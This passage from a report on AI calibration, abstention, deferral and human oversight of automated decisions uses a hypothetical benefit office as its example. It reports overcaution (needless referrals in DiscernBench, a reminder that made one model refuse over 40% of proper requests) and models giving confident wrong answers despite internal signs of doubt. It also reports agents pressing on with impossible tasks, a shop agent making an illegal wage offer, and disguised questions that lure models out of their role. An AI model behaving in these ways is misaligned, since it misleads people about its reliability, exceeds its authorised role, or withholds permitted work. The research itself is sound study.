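The earlier threshold of 95% would send cases with irregular earnings to a clerk, who would do worse than the system at the arithmetic. Learning-to-defer methods avoid this by training the system on the expert's record as well as on the right answers. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a single model that either predicts or hands the case over, and that adapts to the strengths of the person who will receive it. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) presents a method that estimates the answer and each expert's accuracy on the case separately, which would suit an office where one clerk knows tenancy law and another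 knows payroll.

The office would need records of its clerks' decisions on many claims whose right answers it later established, and most offices don't keep such records. The estimates also come from past claims, so they are no more reliable than any other score when a new kind of claim arrives. Clerks may also do worse on deferred claims than their past records suggest if they receive only the hardest ones.

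### Language models' stated confidence

An office that uses a general-purpose model can ask it to rate its confidence. These ratings are informative but often far too high. In tests of question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Under the office's rule, it would decide nearly every claim, at an expected cost of 180 per claim. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material.

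A model can be more accurate than others yet worse at judging whether its own answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. On a measure that penalises misplaced confidence, two models did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a person would by guessing at random and reporting that they were guessing.

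*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol on open problems in research mathematics. The model chose problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its ranking was still useful, since it solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70.

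Benefit claims are much easier than open conjectures, so that gap won't be the same size, but the distinction between ranking and calibration still applies. If clerks can review 200 claims a week, a good ranking is enough to choose which 200. It doesn't show whether the remaining claims are safe to automate, because that depends on their actual error rate. The office can estimate this rate by checking a random sample of claims at each level of stated confidence.

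Part of the problem seems to be how models express confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activations contain a well-calibrated estimate of whether its answer is right, but that the confidence the model states is almost unrelated to this estimate. Adjusting the output to match the internal estimate greatly improved calibration. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which customers who rent a model over the internet do not have.

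### Declining to answer

A model can also decline to answer, or abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions with no good answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the question doesn't state it. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training, and they often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that reasoning models had detected that a problem was unsolvable before they answered it anyway.

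Developers have long since replaced these models, but newer ones still differ widely. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, a record at the time, but had a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and declined only about 6%. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored better overall than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that the model's 4.2% was the lowest rate among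 models that get at least 45% of the questions right. That figure comes from a revised version of the benchmark, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

OpenAI's own explanation for hallucinations is that ordinary training and tests reward guessing (presented in French in Storchan, 2026, *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*). If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

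One remedy is to reward abstention more than a wrong answer but less than a right one. If wrong answers earn 0, right answers earn 1 and abstentions earn 0.8, a model does better by answering only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. This builds Chow's rule into training. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that standard training with such a reward could produce a model that always abstained. They changed the training objective to maintain the pressure to solve problems throughout training. On a hard mathematics competition, their most cautious setting cut a small model's wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while reducing its right answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

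That is a very good exchange, but at least a third of the answers the model still gave were wrong, so its accuracy would be far below the office's 95%. The model had trained only on mathematics, but its caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, its most cautious setting scored 0.677 on a combined measure of abstaining when it should and answering when it should, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size.

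### Agents that should stop or ask

An agent may need to abandon a task it can't complete. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing a tool that every successful attempt had used, such as the one for making payments. They told each model to judge first whether the task was possible. GPT-5.5 went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and the worst of the nine models went ahead with 73.9%. In simulated customer service for shops and airlines, the setting most like a benefit office, GPT-5.5 went ahead with 35.5% of the impossible tasks.

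In other cases the agent could finish the task if it asked somebody a question. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary facts from each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing facts. Four leading models completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks when given all the facts, but only 5% to 39% when they had to work out what to ask.

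The test is strict because a model that misses one fact fails the whole task, and newer models have since come out. The models tested also failed in different ways. OpenAI's asked too few questions, while Google's asked many badly aimed ones on the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions in one of the two fields, and it also improved in the other, so the skill does not seem to be tied to one subject.

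The fixed figure of 50 does not include the delay that each question causes to others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this delay with several agents that share one person's attention. The best moment to ask then depends on how busy the person is and how many searches have already failed. An office that adds agents without adding clerks will increase the delay that every review causes.

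### Requests outside the remit

A request can be clear and answerable but still outside the system's scope. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a user asking a clinical research platform's assistant for a diagnosis. Answering could break professional or legal rules even if the diagnosis is correct, so a high probability of being correct does not justify answering.

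Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave models 21 narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments, and asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects. They asked each question plainly and then again in wording that made it resemble the model's proper work. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Proper requests accepted | Plain outside questions refused | Disguised outside questions refused |
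|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 could already recognise cases they should not decide, but a test that used only undisguised questions would not have distinguished them from Qwen-3. Answering one question outside its role could also make a model more likely to answer others. After Llama-3.3 had answered a disguised question of this kind in a personnel role, its refusal rate for undisguised ones fell from 99.6% to 53.0%.

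Adding a reminder after each question to return to the original instructions raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions to 85.4%, with almost no increase in refusals of proper requests. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse more than 40% of proper requests, so an office has to test such a fix on the model it uses.

### Familiar-looking cases that raise a new question

A claim that belongs to the system's ordinary work is a harder case than the disguised exam questions, which were still about the wrong subject. Suppose a tenant's payslips, bank statements and tenancy agreement all match, and the office's tool correctly finds the documents in order, with 99% confidence. But the tenant writes in a covering letter that her partner opens her post and must not find out about the claim, and the office's standard letter goes to her home.

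No statistical method described so far would defer this claim. The score is well calibrated, the conformal set contains one answer, and the documents look like thousands of others. These methods all estimate whether the system has correctly answered the question it was built for, which here is whether the documents match, so more test data on document matching would not help.

A general-purpose model has an advantage here, because it can read the letter and may notice the danger. The office can also give it written instructions on when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) includes instructions that require an agent to quit if it doesn't know enough to judge whether its actions might do harm. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has the agent record why it stopped, with categories such as insufficient evidence, a conflict of policies or a limit on its authority.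 These distinctions are useful because the office must respond differently to each problem. It can ask for a better photograph of a blurred payslip, but the tenant's letter has to go to someone who can change where the office sends its post.

Telling models to look for reasons not to decide a case can produce many false alarms. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested eight older models on 2,400 requests based on accident investigations and emergency records. The right response to each was to comply, refuse or refer the matter upwards. Models working alone chose correctly 59% of the time on average, and needlessly referred 4% of the cases they should have settled themselves. Adding three specialist agents, one each to look for policy breaches, hidden harm and a need for oversight, raised needless referrals to 28% and lowered accuracy to 55%. When a single specialist considered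 all three questions, needless referrals were 16% and accuracy was 60%.

Some of the damage came from how the final model combined the advice. When only one of the three specialists recommended referral, one model followed that specialist 70% of the time. When only one recommended complying, the model almost never followed it. This bias towards referral makes sense if missing a hidden harm would be very serious, but at a 28% rate of unnecessary referral, the office would send clerks 280 of every 1,000 claims that did not need them.

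The office can also use methods that do not depend on the system detecting a problem. It can keep certain decisions for people, whatever the confidence score, and give every claimant a simple way to ask for a person. Clerks can read a random sample of the claims the system decided with high confidence, including the covering letters. They would sometimes find a letter like this tenant's only after the office had written to the claimant's home, but they could then add the question to the system's checks for later claims.

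## Can human supervisors catch a system's mistakes?

A clerk who read the tenant's covering letter would have changed the postal address, regardless of the system's confidence that her documents were in order. Institutions have people supervise systems largely because a person may have information the system lacks. People catch mistakes when they have the missing fact and enough time to use it. Otherwise, they often miss the system's errors and add some of their own.

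### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

Meehl agreed that every case is unique, but he did not conclude that experts should overrule a formula whenever a case seems special. His book quotes an objection from another psychologist, Gordon Allport. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport argued, a particular delinquent doesn't have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes in his own life make it certain either that he will or that he won't. But an official who has to decide today seldom knows all those causes,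 so the 80% may be the best information available.

The more accurate a system is, the stronger a supervisor's evidence must be to justify overriding it. Suppose the benefit office's tool is right about whether to pay in 90% of claims, and wrong payments and wrong refusals are equally bad. The odds that it is wrong about a claim are 1 to 9. A clerk should override it only if a mistake is more likely than not, so the clerk's evidence must be more than nine times as likely to appear when the tool is wrong as when it is right. If the tool is right 99% of the time, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely. An employer's letter explaining that one payslip covers two months would easily be strong enough, but a feeling that the tenant sounded evasive on the phone would not, because many honest people sound evasive when they are worried about their rent.

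Experts given the same cases as a formula seldom beat it. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts in 6% to 16%. Many of the remaining studies were close to a tie, which still favours the formula if it is cheaper. But these studies compared formulas with experts working alone, whereas a supervisor sees the system's answer and can choose when to reject it.

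### Bail judges who overruled an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured what happens when bail judges can override an algorithm. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, judges receive the algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and they often reject it. The algorithm predicts misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime.

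A judge who jails more people will see less misconduct, however well the judge predicts it. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. Nobody could observe how jailed defendants would have behaved on release, so the researchers used other judges' records, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had in their bail study.

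The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The good judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, though much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the good judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The others also detained more low-risk defendants after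 a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence.

The law tells these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to score them on that alone. Scoring a benefit clerk only on fraud would be less fair, because the clerk may have good reasons to override the tool that have nothing to do with fraud. Even so, the benefit office can't assume that its most senior clerks are the best people to overrule the tool. It has to record each override and check how it turned out.

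### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Since 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real figures. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with the correct ones, which were calculated later. Staff investigated almost 60% of the calls that were shown a score of 11 to 15 but should have had a higher one, and about 30% of the other calls in that range. Their suspicions were usually sound, as more than half of the investigations into these underrated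 calls led the county to offer services, compared with 15% for other calls in the same range.

Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool placed under the approval rule, and 57% of those it placed there wrongly. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons, but the fault probably led investigators to visit others who didn't.

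Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and a correct score is itself only a prediction. Nobody assigned the errors at random, so the results can't show which features of the office helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the most important feature was that staff could still hear the caller and look up the family's records. Staff could see the history that the tool had read as zero, which made the fault much like a broken-leg case. They also had time to look, and they had learned to judge calls before the tool existed.

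The bail judges were trying to predict better than an algorithm that had no comparable fault, and most of them failed. A benefit clerk is therefore more likely to help by checking whether the tool has misread a payslip than by guessing whether a correctly assessed tenant will turn out to be dishonest.

### Why supervision gets worse over time

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why a supervisor's job can become harder as a system improves. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers automated normal operation and left an operator to watch for problems and take over if necessary.

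People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a display where little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but someone has to notice when it stops working.

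Taking over is difficult too. Operators lose skills they don't use, and they need those skills most when something has gone wrong. They also need to know the current state of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a sense of what it was doing, whereas someone called in by an alarm has to act without that preparation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

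Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, a human supervisor has no sound basis for deciding which of its answers to accept. She called this supervision "an impossible task". Her argument applies directly to AI, although supervision is more feasible in the benefit office, where a clerk can check the tool's reading of a payslip against the payslip itself. It is close to impossible for a fraud score that combines 200 facts about a tenant.

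Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes mistakes harder to catch. A clerk might pay a false claim because the tool didn't flag it, or refuse an honest one because the tool did, despite contrary evidence in the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased the bias, while having to answer to others for a decision reduced it. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and ignore a useful system after seeing it fail.

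Supervisors may also have good personal reasons to agree with a system. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. One explanation is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice will take less of the blame if the release goes badly. If so, better information about risk would not be enough, because supervisors would still be safer agreeing. A benefit clerk who overrides a fraud flag takes a similar personal risk, so a high rate of agreement with the tool doesn't show that clerks are checking it.

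### Colonoscopy without the AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors at four centres in Poland had lost skill after they started using AI. The doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how the doctors worked without it.

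The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the arrival, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be quite small or very large. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain it.

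Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may have affected the result because patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how many growths they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these growths matter more for cancer.

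Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. The doctors may have changed a habit instead. Zhou mentions an experiment in which people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less when an AI system was marking growths. A doctor used to waiting for the marks might search less widely on days without them. An organisation could probably reverse that habit more easily than a loss of skill, but until then patients would be no better off.

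This finding isn't a reason to keep the AI out of the clinic, because Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. The earlier finding matters more for plans that depend on doctors to notice what the AI has missed, since the doctors would need to search as carefully as before.

### When people and AI do better together

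The broadest evidence on combining people with AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

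Differences are given in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people and AI together did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An employer who looked only at the first figure would think the arrangement was working well, even though the AI alone might have done better.

The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with these accuracy rates:

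| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one, for example, has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, although developers often offer these as aids to oversight.

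The experiments varied widely, and many used tasks much simpler than an institution's. They also measured average performance. A supervisor who slightly lowers accuracy could still be worth having if that person prevents a rare disaster, and average performance on bird photographs can't show whether this happens. But AI systems now beat people at many more tasks than they did in 2023, so the unfavourable case, in which the AI outperforms the person, has probably become more common.

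Supervisors may find a language model's mistakes harder to catch than a classifier's. The management consultants who advised on a company's brands had the final say and were good at the task without AI. By Vaccaro and colleagues' pattern, GPT-4 should have helped them, but it made them wrong more often. A well-written argument from GPT-4 for the wrong brand may be harder to reject than a wrong label from a hotel-review classifier. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment didn't compare the two kinds of output.

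There is less evidence on how well people supervise agents. In Anthropic's shop, the employees who objected to the onion contract and the low wage supplied decisive facts that the agent had not taken into account, but Andon's staff let Luna overlook an employee's lateness for months. Nobody counted the mistakes that people missed in these shops, so we can't tell what share they caught.

### Oversight as a justification for bad tools

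Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms. Drawing on evidence like this, he argued that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools. A city that could not defend automatic refusals might get approval for them by adding a clerk to sign each one, and could then blame the clerk if a refusal proved wrong.

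Overseers often work in poor conditions. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Officials can also use human review as a defence. The US Department of Veterans Affairs did this when journalists exposed the faults in its contract tool, though outsiders could not check how much the reviewers had changed.

The best evidence against Green's argument comes from Allegheny County, where staff had real information and real discretion, and protected some children whom a fully automatic system would have passed over. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that designers should let people overrule a system. The best bail judges also made better decisions with an algorithm than the algorithm would have made alone.

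These positions are closer than they look. Green would still let people oversee algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and put both to public review. Allegheny's arrangement could plausibly pass this test, though oversight by a clerk with two minutes per file probably couldn't. Green's argument is strongest against rules that require a human in the process but don't require anyone to measure which mistakes that human catches.

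### Comparing ways to organise review

The benefit office could organise its review in several ways. The evidence for choosing between them is mostly indirect, because the experiments described here compared people with systems rather than one kind of review with another.

**Having clerks approve every case** resembles the arrangement in most of Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments. It reduces errors only if clerks correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose the tool gets 100 of every 1,000 claims wrong. If clerks correct 60 of those but also overturn 10% of the 900 correct decisions, the office ends up with 40 + 90 = 130 wrong decisions. With 60 corrections, clerks would have to overturn fewer than 6.7% of the correct decisions to reduce the total. The office can't tell from the number of overrides whether clerks are helping, because the 150 overrides in this example might look like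 evidence of careful checking.

**Reviewing only consequential steps** gives clerks more time for each decision. If they have two minutes for each of 1,000 claims and the tool refuses 150, reviewing only the refusals would give them about 13 minutes for each one, enough to read the covering letter and ring the employer. Allegheny County did something like the reverse when it made staff get approval to disagree with a high score. That may have made sense where the danger was missing an abused child, but in the benefit office a similar rule would make a wrong refusal harder to correct.

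This design relies on someone identifying the consequential steps in advance. Humans controlled purchases in Anthropic's shop, but this did not prevent the agent from making the illegal wage offer in a chat message. For an agent in the benefit office, the list of consequential steps would have to include promises to tenants and changes to the queue order, as well as payments and refusals.

Checking a random sample of claims takes little work and shows roughly how often the tool is wrong. If clerks check 300 claims chosen at random and find no mistakes, the office can be 95% confident that they would find mistakes in fewer than about 1% of all claims. This matches the true error rate only if clerks notice every mistake. If they notice only half, the true rate could be nearly 2%. Sampling doesn't help a tenant whose claim isn't in the sample, so it suits decisions that the office can put right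 later.

**Judging a case before seeing the system's answer** prevents that answer from influencing the clerk's first opinion. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that researchers test measures of this general type, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, as protection against loss of skill. It also resembles Bainbridge's proposal that operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift. The drawback is the extra work. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. The office could limit the extra work by using this method only for its random sample. A third person would then need to settle any disagreement between the clerk and the system, since the clerk may be the one who is wrong.

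**Appeals** draw on the knowledge of the person affected, who is the most likely to know a relevant fact that the system lacks. But a successful appeal may correct one case without fixing the cause, as Robodebt continued after a tribunal ruled against its method. People also have to know that a decision was made, understand the reason and have the energy to appeal. They are unlikely to appeal against an overpayment, and a patient whose sepsis an alert system missed usually can't appeal.

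The benefit office would probably do best to have clerks review every refusal before it goes out and judge a small random sample of the other claims without seeing the tool's answer. Every claimant would also have an easy way to reach a person. This would take less work than having clerks approve every decision, and it would give them enough ordinary claims to stay in practice.

### What a supervisor needs

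A supervisor needs information that doesn't come from the system. In the benefit office, this means the payslip, the covering letter and a phone number for the employer. A summary written by the system would repeat its mistakes. Clerks also need to hear what happened to the claims on which they overrode the system, or they can't learn which of their hunches are right.

Institutions have to set aside time for staff to check the system's decisions. A clerk who must approve 200 claims in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, even without breaks. If the office introduced the tool to save staff time, its manager will be tempted to count such short reviews as a saving and to raise the target whenever clerks meet it.

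Allegheny's staff had learned the work before the tool arrived, and Bainbridge warned that later generations of operators would not have that advantage. A clerk hired next year may never have assessed a claim without the tool. New clerks should therefore spend some time assessing claims without it, and experienced clerks should do so regularly to keep their skills.

Clerks must be able to refuse the tool's advice in practice as well as on paper. If they must explain overrides but not agreements, they will find it easier to agree when they are busy. The office could ask for a short reason in both cases, and make clear that it won't punish a reasonable override that turns out badly. Clerks also need the power to get the tool switched off. When Allegheny's staff corrected one family's score, the fault kept producing wrong scores for others, and only someone who could act on the pattern of errors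 could stop it.

The office can test all of this before it relies on its clerks. It could mix invented claims into the ordinary work, some with known mistakes and some that the tool has handled correctly, and count how many of each the clerks overturn. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The office can reduce that risk by telling clerks that some files are tests and showing them afterwards which ones.

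## What do law and regulation say about use beyond a stated purpose?

The benefit office has so far relied on its own tests and clerks to keep its tool to work it does well. In several fields, regulators also expect somebody to state what a system is for and to show that it works for that purpose. Their rules differ in who draws the boundary and in what follows when someone crosses it:

| | Who sets the boundary | Evidence | Use outside the boundary |
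|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles in California | Manufacturer, with a state permit | Test miles and a safety case | The vehicle must be unable to drive itself there |
| Medical software in the US | Manufacturer, with the regulator's review | Depends on the device's risk | The manufacturer needs new permission, but doctors can often go ahead |
| Models in US banks | The bank | Validation and independent challenge | The bank should analyse the new use, but the guidance isn't binding |
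| High-risk AI in the European Union (EU) | The company that supplies the system | Technical documents and a formal assessment | Whoever changes the purpose can take on the supplier's duties |

### A boundary built into the vehicle

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its manufacturer intends it to drive itself, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for these vehicles, and its 2026 rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, let the manufacturer choose the domain. The manufacturer must certify that the vehicle is designed to be incapable of driving itself outside those conditions. It must also explain what the vehicle will do if conditions change on the road, for instance whether it will pull over when heavy rain begins.

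In California, a company needs at least 100,000 test miles before it can put an ordinary driverless car into commercial service, and a million for a heavy truck, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The tests must cover the whole intended operating domain, so a company can't test only on quiet suburban roads and then open a service downtown. But 100,000 miles is weak evidence about rare events. A car that covered that distance without a serious crash could still, at 95% confidence, have one about every 33,000 miles. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its domain, which the DMV may ask outside experts to review.

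A manufacturer that wants to widen the domain has to apply again. Covington lists seven kinds of change that need a modified permit, including changes to the days of operation. For an ordinary car, the California DMV requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles. The state can also narrow the domain. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists powers to limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, and the weather in which its vehicles operate.

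Other countries may soon adopt similar rules. A United Nations forum approved an international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a related draft that would also require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities.

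A vehicle can stay within its boundary because its sensors and maps detect most of the conditions that define that boundary. The benefit office's tool cannot detect a change in how its marks are used. If the manager starts treating them as signs of fraud, the tool still receives the same payslips and returns the same marks.

### Medical software and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, by their intended use, which is the purpose the manufacturer gives them in its labelling and other claims. The evidence the FDA requires depends on the device's risk. For many devices, the manufacturer has to show that the product is as safe and effective as one already on sale, while the riskiest devices need their own proof of safety and effectiveness.

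A manufacturer that wants to sell a device for a new intended use generally has to apply to the FDA again. A doctor, however, can usually use an authorised device for another purpose, because the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. This lets doctors help patients with unusual conditions, but it also means that a hospital can use software for a purpose for which the FDA has seen no evidence.

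Developers update AI models often, and a new application for every update would be slow. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will develop, test and release them, and what effects the changes could have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without applying again for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, August 2025), replaced the December 2024 version described in Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024).

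Suppose a company sells software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs from four types of camera. Nearly identical models of this kind can behave differently on photographs from a fifth type. The company could name the fifth camera in its plan and state how many photographs it will test and how accurate the software must be. If the software passes, the company can release the update. It couldn't use the plan to start offering the software as a test for brain tumours, because that would be a new intended use.

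This arrangement fixes the pass mark before anyone knows the result, so the company can't lower the mark after a disappointing test, but it works only for changes that somebody foresaw.

### Model validation in banks

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. On 17 April 2026, the US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on such models. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

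Each bank decides what its models are for and how thoroughly to check them. Validators examine a model's design and assumptions and compare its outputs with what later happened. The bank then keeps monitoring the model as customers and markets change. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get it changed. A bank could easily satisfy the first two conditions and neglect the third, in which case a model could stay in use despite sound criticism because nobody has to answer it.

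The Federal Reserve recognises in its guidance that a sound and accurate model can still be very risky if someone misapplies it. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts which credit card customers will miss a payment, and wants to use it to set mortgage terms. Under the guidance, it would be good practice to analyse the new use and its limits, and to review whether existing controls are enough. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it, but if the need is urgent, it can use the model before validation as long as it limits that use or monitors the model more closely.

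The guidance is not binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also has gaps that matter for other institutions. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so Robodebt's income averaging would not count as a model. It also defines model risk by adverse financial consequences, which does not fit well when a wrongful refusal costs the bank nothing.

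It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing for this guidance. Banks must still choose suitable controls for these systems themselves. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about these systems, so more specific guidance may follow.

### Changing a system's purpose under the EU AI Act

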